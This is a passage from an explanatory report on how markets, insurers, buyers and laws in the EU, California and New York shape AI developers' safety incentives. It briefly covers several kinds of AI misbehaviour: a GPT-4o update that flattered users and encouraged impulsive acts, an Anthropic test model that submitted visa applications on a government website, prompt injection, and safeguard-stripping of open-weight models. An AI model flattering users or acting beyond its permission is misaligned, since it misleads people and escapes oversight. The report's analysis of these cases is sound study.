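The members of a mutual insurer would also be competitors, so a developer may not want rivals' engineers examining its unreleased models. Members might also write standards that newcomers can't afford to meet. Competition authorities could see joint decisions about when a model is safe enough to release as an agreement to slow down. A mutual with five members would also spread risk poorly, because one accident could use up all its money and the same weakness might exist in every member's models.

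In a 2025 article, Trout doubts that developers would set up the right kind of insurer by themselves, because careful developers might not want to share the losses of careless ones, and careless developers might not want to be inspected. The article recommends that the law require developers to insure against catastrophes and forbid them to do so through an insurer owned by a single developer, since that developer would again be judging its own risks.

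## Do customers pay for safety?

Even if a developer needs no regulator's approval and has never lost in court, customers could give it a commercial reason to invest in safety by refusing to buy unsafe models or paying more for safe ones. These customers include businesses, governments and consumers, who differ a great deal in what they can find out about a model before buying it and in how hard they can bargain.

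### How a business purchase sets requirements

Before a large company buys software, its security staff usually send the seller a questionnaire. They ask who can read the company's data, how quickly the seller fixes security flaws, and whether it trains models on what customers type. The seller supports its answers with outside evidence, such as a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines its security controls. Lawyers then write the important promises into the contract, often including a guaranteed level of uptime and a duty to report data breaches. A seller that does badly on the questionnaire may be rejected before the two sides discuss price.

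*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes purchasing standards as a form of governance. It points out that Walmart and Apple influence their suppliers' working conditions and environmental practices as well as product quality. As an example of a useful audit, it cites Zoom, which hired two security firms to examine its product after the pandemic brought it many new users and much criticism. Zoom then introduced end-to-end encryption. But the US Federal Trade Commission was also investigating Zoom's claims about encryption at the time, so customers weren't the only source of pressure.

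ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organization manages AI. A certified company must have an AI policy, make named people responsible for it, and assess how its systems could affect individuals and society. An outside body checks that the company does this. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, and several cloud companies are also certified.

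An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the company's management and gives little information about any particular model. The company decides how much risk is acceptable and which of the standard's 38 listed controls apply to it, though it has to justify leaving any out. Two certified developers can therefore sell models with very different rates of dangerous answers. Certification involves an outside checker, which is one sign of a release condition, but the standard sets no threshold that a model could fail.

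Contracts can also move the cost of an accident back to the seller through an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's losses if somebody sues. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants, as long as they had used the built-in filters. Tomei and colleagues note that some AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities to maintain sales. An indemnity gives the developer a reason to prevent whatever it covers. The best-known indemnities cover copyright claims, which worry corporate lawyers, but not harm to a stranger attacked with the model's help.

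### Whose safety does the buyer pay for?

Suppose a company can choose between two models, and the safer one costs $100,000 a year more. Each year, it would save the company an expected $60,000 in losses from data leaks and interruptions, and save people outside the company an expected $200,000 in losses from fraud and other harm. The added safety is worth $260,000 in total, but a company that counts only its own losses would buy the cheaper model. It would buy the safer one if the law or an angry public made it bear more than $40,000 of the harm to others.

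| Property | Who suffers if it is missing? | Can a business check it before buying? |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy of the buyer's data | The buyer and its customers | Partly, through audits and contracts |
| Uptime | The buyer | Yes, from service records |
| Resistance to hijacked instructions | The buyer, sometimes its customers | Partly, by attacking a trial version |
| Admitting ignorance instead of guessing | The buyer and anyone who relies on the answer | Yes, with questions whose answers it knows |
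| Refusing to help criminals | Mostly strangers | Partly, but it has little reason to |
| Staying under human control | The buyer in small failures, anybody in large ones | Hardly |

Agents that read outside material are vulnerable to prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner. A company whose agent could send its files to a thief has an interest in preventing this.

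Surveys suggest that corporate buyers rank capability first and security somewhere close behind. The investment firm Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical leaders and found that only 11% had changed AI suppliers in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. The firm concluded that companies switch to the best-performing model rather than save money on an older one whose price has fallen. Another investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, surveyed 100 chief information officers the same year and reported that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability.

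Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI, and both firms' surveys are more than a year old in a market that changes quickly. "Security" in such surveys also tends to mean the security of the buyer's own data, so a chief information officer could rank it first without ever asking whether the model would help someone write a computer virus.

### Models that guess

Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess at answers, even though guessing should be among the easiest faults for customers to punish. It harms the buyer, and anyone can test for it.

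Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort.

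A high rate of guessing when a model doesn't know the answer doesn't necessarily mean many wrong answers, because a model that knows more has fewer occasions to guess. If one model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, it gives 236 wrong answers. A second model that answers only 500 correctly but guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest gives 20. In this made-up case, the second model is much safer for someone who can't check the answers, but the first is more useful to someone who can.

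These figures show that a developer can sell a leading model with a guessing rate many times higher than a rival's. Part of the reason may be that many buyers judge models on tasks such as coding, where a program either runs or doesn't. Others may prefer a confident answer to "I don't know." The figures don't show what customers bought, so they can't prove that buyers ignore guessing.

### Cheap models from China

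American companies' use of Chinese models is a harder test of whether buyers put safety ahead of price. Chinese developers publish many open-weight models, which anyone can download. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published an investigation of why American companies use them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributed their use to cost, customization and performance close to that of the best American models. The House Select Committee on China had already acknowledged the same attractions that July in *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), which publicized a letter to the delivery company.

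The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. It also reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

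The chairmen compare this to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone equipment. A House committee warned in 2012 that Huawei's equipment endangered American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert, said in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) that companies would "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to cut their initial costs.

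That seems too harsh on Airbnb, which runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States so that customers' conversations don't go to Alibaba. The timing also isn't evidence that the companies defied an explicit warning, because the National Security Agency and two other agencies issued their joint advisory in September 2026, five months after the committees had begun investigating companies that were already using the models. The committees presented the three companies as examples and, in the portions Bot Mutiny reviewed, did not accuse them of breaking any law.

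Running a model on American servers does not fix faults inside the model, however. The committees warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. Hidden faults are much harder for a buyer to compare than prices, because even months of testing might not show whether a model has any.

A model can also endanger people who never chose to use it. The chairmen write that anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks in the fall of 2026 by an attacker who reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. A company that uses a DeepSeek model to sort invoices loses nothing when someone else uses one to hack a bank, so it has no commercial reason to pay more for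 a model that would have refused.

The investigation gives fairly good evidence that a low price can outweigh uncertain risks, and weaker evidence that buyers neglect risks they can control. Its chairmen were also making a political case for an American open-weight program and for keeping Chinese models out of federal contracts. They concede that much of the use of Chinese models is hard to track, so nobody knows how many companies considered them and turned them down.

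### What governments can demand

A government can refuse to buy from any company that doesn't meet its safety requirements. The US military had a budget of $916 billion when Tomei and colleagues wrote, more than almost any other customer could spend. Its suppliers must meet one of three tiers of cybersecurity standards, depending on how sensitive their work is. Such requirements can work like certification, but they bind only companies that want the government's business.

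Customers' requirements can be demanding. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what Anthropic went through to sell its model, Claude, for defense work. The Defense Department vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance. Cloud providers and the department also test each new version of Claude, without Anthropic's supervision, before anyone uses it in operations.

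But a government can also use its purchasing rules to remove safeguards. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many federal agencies, published a draft clause called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the clause would have let the government use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden the vendor's own safety policies. It would also have made contractors responsible for their suppliers' compliance. For example, a 200-person company selling a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs would have had to certify that a large AI developer complied with every provision, even though the company had bought the developer's model on standard terms it couldn't negotiate.

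The GSA softened its proposed clause in June, dropping the sweeping license and giving contractors more protection, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, still expect it to impose substantial obligations on companies that process government data. Both versions protected the government as a customer. The main change was that the GSA no longer demanded the right to use the model in ways its developer considered unsafe.

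### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The same question led to an open conflict between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic had relaxed many of its usual restrictions for the military, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It kept its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or switch Claude off.

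In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable but that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. Hegseth gave the company three days to agree.

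Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The department then formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk," under laws meant to protect government systems from sabotage.

Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" if they stood in full. More than a hundred corporate customers told the company they worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the FDA. Anthropic made the revenue estimate while asking a court for help, so it had reason to stress the damage. A court order in March suspended the measures before they took full effect, and Anthropic still completed a record stock offering in November.

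Two courts reached opposite conclusions about parallel designations made under different laws. In August the California district court found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. The judge noted that the department kept negotiating after the designation, with one official writing "we are very close here," which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

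Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the supply-risk designation "a spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

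The department had a serious argument that elected governments and the laws that bind them should decide how an army fights, and that a supplier able to forbid a lawful operation has power nobody voted to give it. A commander also needs to know that a tool will work during a battle. Anthropic replied that it understood its model's failures better than the department did, and that it had offered to help the department switch suppliers.

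Whoever was right, this powerful buyer pushed hard for some safety properties and against others. It wanted secure systems and a model that nobody could tamper with. It opposed the limits that protected outsiders, such as Americans who might be watched and people an autonomous weapon might kill by mistake. Still, the department has its own reason to test such weapons carefully, because an unreliable one can also kill its own soldiers.

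For a developer that cares only about profit, the episode raises *c*, the cost of keeping a safety property, by the value of the business it might lose. Dropping the two limits would have cost Anthropic little in fines or damages, since the uses they ruled out were supposed to be lawful. Its refusal suggests other motives, such as conviction, its reputation or the loyalty of its staff. If the California court was right about the government's reasons, rivals might conclude that they can keep such limits if they negotiate quietly or, just as plausibly, that it is safer not to ask for any.

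We can't generalize about governments from one dispute with one administration. But safeguards sometimes get in a customer's way even when there is no dispute over principle. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. The agency wanted fewer refusals because it has good reasons to ask about dangerous germs. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

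### Why consumers cannot judge safety

A person choosing a chatbot has no security staff and no lawyer to negotiate the contract. The economist George Akerlof described the resulting problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using second-hand cars. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw their cars, which lowers the average quality.

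Suppose a careful chatbot costs $15 a month to provide and is worth $18 to a user, while a careless one costs $8 and is worth $10. If users can't tell them apart and half the chatbots are careful, users will pay the average value, $14. The careful developer loses $1 a month on every user, so it either leaves the market or becomes careless. Users then expect carelessness and pay no more than $10, even though they would pay up to $18 for a chatbot they knew was careful. If users can't tell which chatbots are careful, a careful developer can survive only if at least 62.5% of chatbots are careful, which raises the average value to $15.

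Users learn from experience whether a chatbot is slow, dull or obviously wrong. But some qualities stay hidden even after use, and economists call products with such qualities credence goods. Medical treatment is the usual example, because a patient who recovers may never know whether the treatment was needed. The person with epilepsy in the earlier example may likewise never know whether a plausible dosing schedule was right. Many people also use chatbots for free, so they can reward a safer one with their time but not with a higher price.

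Akerlof's remedies were guarantees, brand names and licensing. A brand can work if a company has a lot to lose and the public eventually finds out about its failures. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) describes how Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge, which seemed to confirm the industry's belief that "Safety doesn't sell." Three years later Volvo made the three-point belt standard and let competitors copy it. It went on to build one of the industry's best-known brands on its reputation for safety. Unlike seat belts, though, safeguards against AI misuse are mostly hidden, and they protect strangers rather than the customer.

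### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. Users soon noticed that the updated model praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

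*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what went wrong. During training, a model receives rewards for good answers, and for this update OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought the change had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured flattery, so no test result contradicted the good ones. OpenAI went with the users' preferences and later called this the wrong decision.

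Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times that the trial also showed users were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the new version was too eager to flatter people and keep them talking. If the team was right, this commercial measure improved for much the same reason that the model became less safe.

Public ridicule led OpenAI to reverse the decision within days. Users posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising absurd business ideas and applauding a person who said they had stopped taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began to restore the previous version the next day. It also promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good.

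So consumers can force a company to correct a fault that is funny, obvious and easy to share, but they are much less help when the fault is milder. The version that OpenAI brought back still flattered users, and Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents sued the company, had died two weeks before the April update. Not all users wanted less flattery, either. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less warm GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

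### Could markets govern AI?

Tomei and colleagues think markets could do much more for safety if buyers, insurers and investors had better information. They start from a standard formula for the value of a risky investment:

risk-adjusted value = *E* − *λ* × *σ*.

*E* is the expected return, *σ* measures how much the return could vary, and *λ* is how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. Suppose an ordinary AI product has an expected return of $10 million with a *σ* of $4 million, and a safer version has an expected return of $9.5 million with a *σ* of $2 million. An investor whose *λ* is 0.5 values the ordinary product at $8 million (10 − 0.5 × 4) and the safer one at $8.5 million (9.5 − 0.5 × 2), and so prefers the safer one.

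In their model, *λ* changes when sellers know more than investors do:

*λ* = *λ*₀ × e^(*s* × *I*).

Here *λ*₀ is the investor's attitude with full information, *I* is the size of the information gap, and *s* is how the investor reacts to that gap. If *s* is negative, ignorance makes investors bolder, as might happen during a wave of enthusiasm for AI. With *s* at −0.5 and *I* at 2, *λ* falls from 0.5 to about 0.18. The ordinary product is then worth about $9.3 million to the investor and the safer one $9.1 million, so the investor chooses the ordinary product despite its higher risk. With better disclosure, the investor would choose the safer one.

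But *s* can also be positive, in which case poor information makes investors too cautious and disclosure would bring more money into risky products. Tomei and colleagues allow for both signs but don't measure which is more common. Their formula counts only the investor's returns, so harm to a stranger lowers *E* or raises *σ* only if someone, such as a court or regulator, can make the company pay for it.

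One proposal is for developers to disclose standard facts about how they build models, including where the training data came from, how they tested the models against attackers, and how much computing power they spend each quarter on safety work compared with training and serving models. Buyers could then compare developers without being experts. As a precedent, drug companies already publish their trial methods and still protect their formulas with patents.

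Such figures help only if they reflect real safety work. Tomei and colleagues warn of "safety washing," which they compare to investment funds exaggerating how green they are. They cite research that identified 43 questionable practices in how AI developers and researchers report results. A developer could relabel ordinary testing as safety work, raising its reported spending without changing the model. Outside auditors would need enough access to catch this. Disclosure rules also have to account for company size. In one calculation the paper cites, tripling a start-up's compliance costs turned an operating margin of 13% into a loss of 7%.

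The paper's historical examples are less encouraging than it suggests. Investors pressed the oil company BP to disclose more after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, but only once the spill had cost the company $65 billion. Tomei and colleagues also credit investors' scrutiny with BP's later plan to spend $5 billion a year on moving toward renewable energy. In February 2025 BP cut that spending heavily and put more money into oil and gas, partly because other investors thought its profits were too low.

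Tomei and colleagues don't claim that markets alone can protect society. Where buyers have no reason of their own to want a safeguard, a government could give them an incentive. Arbel proposes a tax credit for people and businesses that use AI services certified as safe. The credit would reward properties that markets undervalue, such as resistance to misuse. Foreign developers would have to meet the same standard to qualify, as foreign manufacturers did when the United States subsidized efficient appliances.

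The credit would have to be large to change what many companies buy. If a certified model costs $10 for a given amount of work and an uncertified open-weight model costs $2, the 10% credit Arbel mentions as an example would bring the certified model down to $9. That might sway a company choosing between two similar American models, but it would have little effect on one that chose Qwen because it was cheap. The certificate would also need tests that can distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, and researchers are still working out how to measure several of the properties on Arbel's list, such as resistance to deception by the model itself.

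## What do general AI laws oblige developers to do?

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that apply to general-purpose models regardless of which products use them. Such a law works like certification only if it can stop a release, someone other than the developer checks compliance, and a breach costs the developer more than the safety work.

| Law | In force in December 2026? | Can it stop a release? | Who checks? | Highest fine |
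|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | Not in advance, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model later | The Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | No | Yes | Usually the provider itself | The same, for most companies |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | State officials, who rely largely on the developer's documents | $1 million per violation |
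| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | No | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### High-risk uses in Europe

The AI Act became law in August 2024. Some of its duties depend on what a system is for. A company that sells AI for a listed high-risk use, such as ranking job applicants, must manage the risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and test the system's accuracy. The system must pass a conformity assessment against these requirements before the company can sell it.

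For most of the listed uses, the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) carries out this assessment itself.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale? | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| AI for hiring, education, credit, policing or critical infrastructure | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | An outside body, unless the provider has fully applied official standards and chooses to assess itself | 2 December 2027 |
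| AI in medical devices and other products that already need outside assessment | Usually the outside body that assesses the product | 2 August 2028 |

A hiring tool must meet a legal condition before release, but its seller decides whether the tool meets it. A regulator may examine the evidence later. Medical devices face a stricter check because the Act builds on the inspections they already needed.

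The hiring and credit rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them by 16 months. The law's text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. The delay had a practical reason, because assessors can't do much without a standard to test against. It also leaves people who apply for jobs or loans without these protections until the end of 2027.

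The Omnibus also narrowed some duties. Under its recitals, AI performs a "safety function" only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software meant solely for convenience or automation doesn't count. As with medical software in the United States, a company's description of its product can affect which rules apply. Machinery mostly no longer falls directly under the AI Act, though the Commission can add AI requirements to the separate machinery rules, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

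### A new European ban

One Omnibus provision tightened the Act, which since 2 December 2026 has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains.

The ban also stops providers from selling systems that weren't designed to make such images, if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals list possible safeguards, including filtering the training data, training the model to refuse and detecting abuse. Safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the danger, even when users try simple ways around them.

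Under this rule, developers can sell a product only if it resists one kind of misuse, to protect people who never bought it. The highest fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Nobody outside the company has to test the system before it is sold, but a failure to resist this misuse is easier to detect than most faults, because a tester can enter the same request several times and look at the pictures.

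Enforcement may be uneven. National authorities received their powers in August 2026, but Data Protection Report (2026) points out that enforcement can begin only once member states have set up those authorities.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The AI Act's other duties concern the model itself. Since August 2025, the developer of a new general-purpose model has had to document it, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Omnibus did not postpone these duties.

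The Act places further duties on developers of the most powerful models, which it says pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model (including by attacking it), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Developers don't need permission to release a model. But since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them, and it can require them to restrict or withdraw a model. The highest fine for a developer with €10 billion in turnover is €300 million, but losing access to the European market could cost far more. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

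The Act gives little detail on how much testing is required or how much risk is acceptable. A code of practice published in July 2025 adds some. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

That chapter covers four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. The developer must define levels of risk in advance, say which are acceptable, and go ahead only if the model stays within the acceptable levels. It must send the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time of release, and must usually bring in outside evaluators. It has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure,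 and ten days to report its model's involvement in a death.

The code comes closer to certification than the Act alone does, but the developer chooses its own limits and can launch before the AI Office approves the report. A manager under deadline pressure may still worry that the Office will read the report afterwards and find that the company ignored its own limit.

### California's SB 53

California's law took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model when they release it. A threshold based on the number of calculations is easy to apply, but a developer that learns to train a dangerous model with fewer calculations could stay below it.

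The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers, which matters because the state has no inspectors who test the models.

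A developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it later if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Because the framework is legally binding, a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise less.

The fines are small. Suppose a developer's framework requires another month of testing, and the delay would cost $50 million in sales. Even if the state were certain to catch a developer that skipped the tests, a single $1 million fine would be 2% of what the developer saved. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in under 18 hours. The publicity from a lawsuit by the attorney general could do more damage than the fine.

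An earlier version of the bill was somewhat tougher. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments lowered the maximum fine from $10 million, limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. In the example above, even a $10 million fine would have cost less than the tests.

### New York's RAISE Act

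New York's law requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, much as California does. The legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025 that would have forbidden them to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026.

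The changes also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less time than in California.

New York's main addition is an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can write detailed rules. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the department's authority to make and enforce rules as broad. Better-defined duties would make violations easier to prove, but the office has not yet shown how it will use these powers.

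### Attempts to override state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order meant to discourage and challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs the courts or Congress to override one. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) is a January memo about the lawyers responsible for challenging state AI laws in court.

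In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block a Colorado law on discrimination by AI in areas such as lending and hiring, and the federal government joined the case. The law firm Proskauer says this appears to be the government's first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law. The Justice Department argued that laws like Colorado's force models to produce false results or promote ideological bias. That argument would be hard to use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which concern catastrophes and mostly require disclosure.

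Members of Congress have drafted two replacements for state AI laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that a bipartisan House draft from June would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. If the government could block releases, a developer that skipped safety work could lose all of a model's revenue, not just $1 million.

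Congress has passed neither. State legislatures have kept regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive the midterm elections but says the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

### The White House's disclosure demand

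On October 9, 2026, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and called this "not optional." Anthropic had just told the government about several incidents it discovered in late September. One of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. Officials processed none of them, and the model did not break into the department's systems.

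The demand has little or no legal force of its own. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the full statement, which cites no law and names no penalty. Eastland describes the threatened consequences as "unspecified." A task force can't create a legal duty by issuing a statement. Congress would have to pass a law, or an agency make a rule under an existing one.

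*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and didn't discuss new laws or rules. It adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, or until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. One of its leaders, the Pentagon official Emil Michael, is to build a system through which developers report break-ins and other problems. Trump called an accord that AI executives signed in September "morally binding."

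Companies may comply with the task force's demand even though it states no penalty. The task force's leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and Anthropic has already seen how much business an angry administration can threaten. The demand also covers far more than state law does. For example, it covers false visa applications that injured nobody, which probably don't count as a critical safety incident in California.

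### How a weak rule can lower safety

Even an enforced rule can make a product less safe if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a game between two companies. One develops a general-purpose model and the other adapts it for a particular use, such as health care. The developer first decides how much to invest in safety and performance. The adapter sees the result and can add to both. They then share the revenue, which rises with the safety and performance of the finished product. Before the game starts, a regulator may set a minimum level of safety for the model, the finished product or both.

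In the paper's basic example, spending on safety doesn't affect the cost of performance, so safety can be considered separately. Let *b*₀ be the safety of the developer's model and *b*₁ the safety of the finished product. One unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the companies split equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Their payoffs from safety are:

developer: ½*b*₁ − *b*₀²

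adapter: ½*b*₁ − (*b*₁ − *b*₀)²

Without regulation, each company adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. Each company stops at 0.25, for a total of 0.5.

Suppose the regulator requires the adapter to sell a product with safety of at least 0.4, a level the product already exceeds. The developer can then invest nothing in safety, because the rule forces the adapter to supply the whole 0.4. The developer's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.2, and total safety falls to 0.4. Without the rule, if the developer invested nothing, the adapter would add only 0.25 and the developer's payoff would fall to 0.125.

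The other rows in the table follow from the same formulas.

| Minimum safety | Developer adds | Adapter adds | Total safety | Developer's payoff | Adapter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 for the finished product | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 for the finished product | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 for the model, 1 for the finished product | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

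In this example, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, a minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and a somewhat higher minimum raises it. At a minimum of 0.6, the adapter loses money on safety but stays in business because it earns 0.1875 from performance. If the minimum is too high, the companies abandon the product.

Regulating both the developer and the adapter can double safety and leave both companies better off. A promise alone wouldn't achieve this. Once the developer had invested 0.5, the adapter would earn 0.25 by keeping its word but 0.3125 by investing only 0.25. The developer would expect this and invest less. A legal minimum prevents the adapter from investing less than it promised.

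Laufer and colleagues prove that the problem isn't limited to these numbers. With quadratic costs of this kind, some weak minimum for the adapter alone will lower safety whenever both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. In their model, a minimum for the developer alone never lowers safety.

The result depends on customers paying for safety. If they paid nothing for it, the companies in the example would invest nothing without regulation, so no rule could reduce their investment. The warning therefore applies much more to properties that buyers value, such as reliability, than to resistance to misuse.

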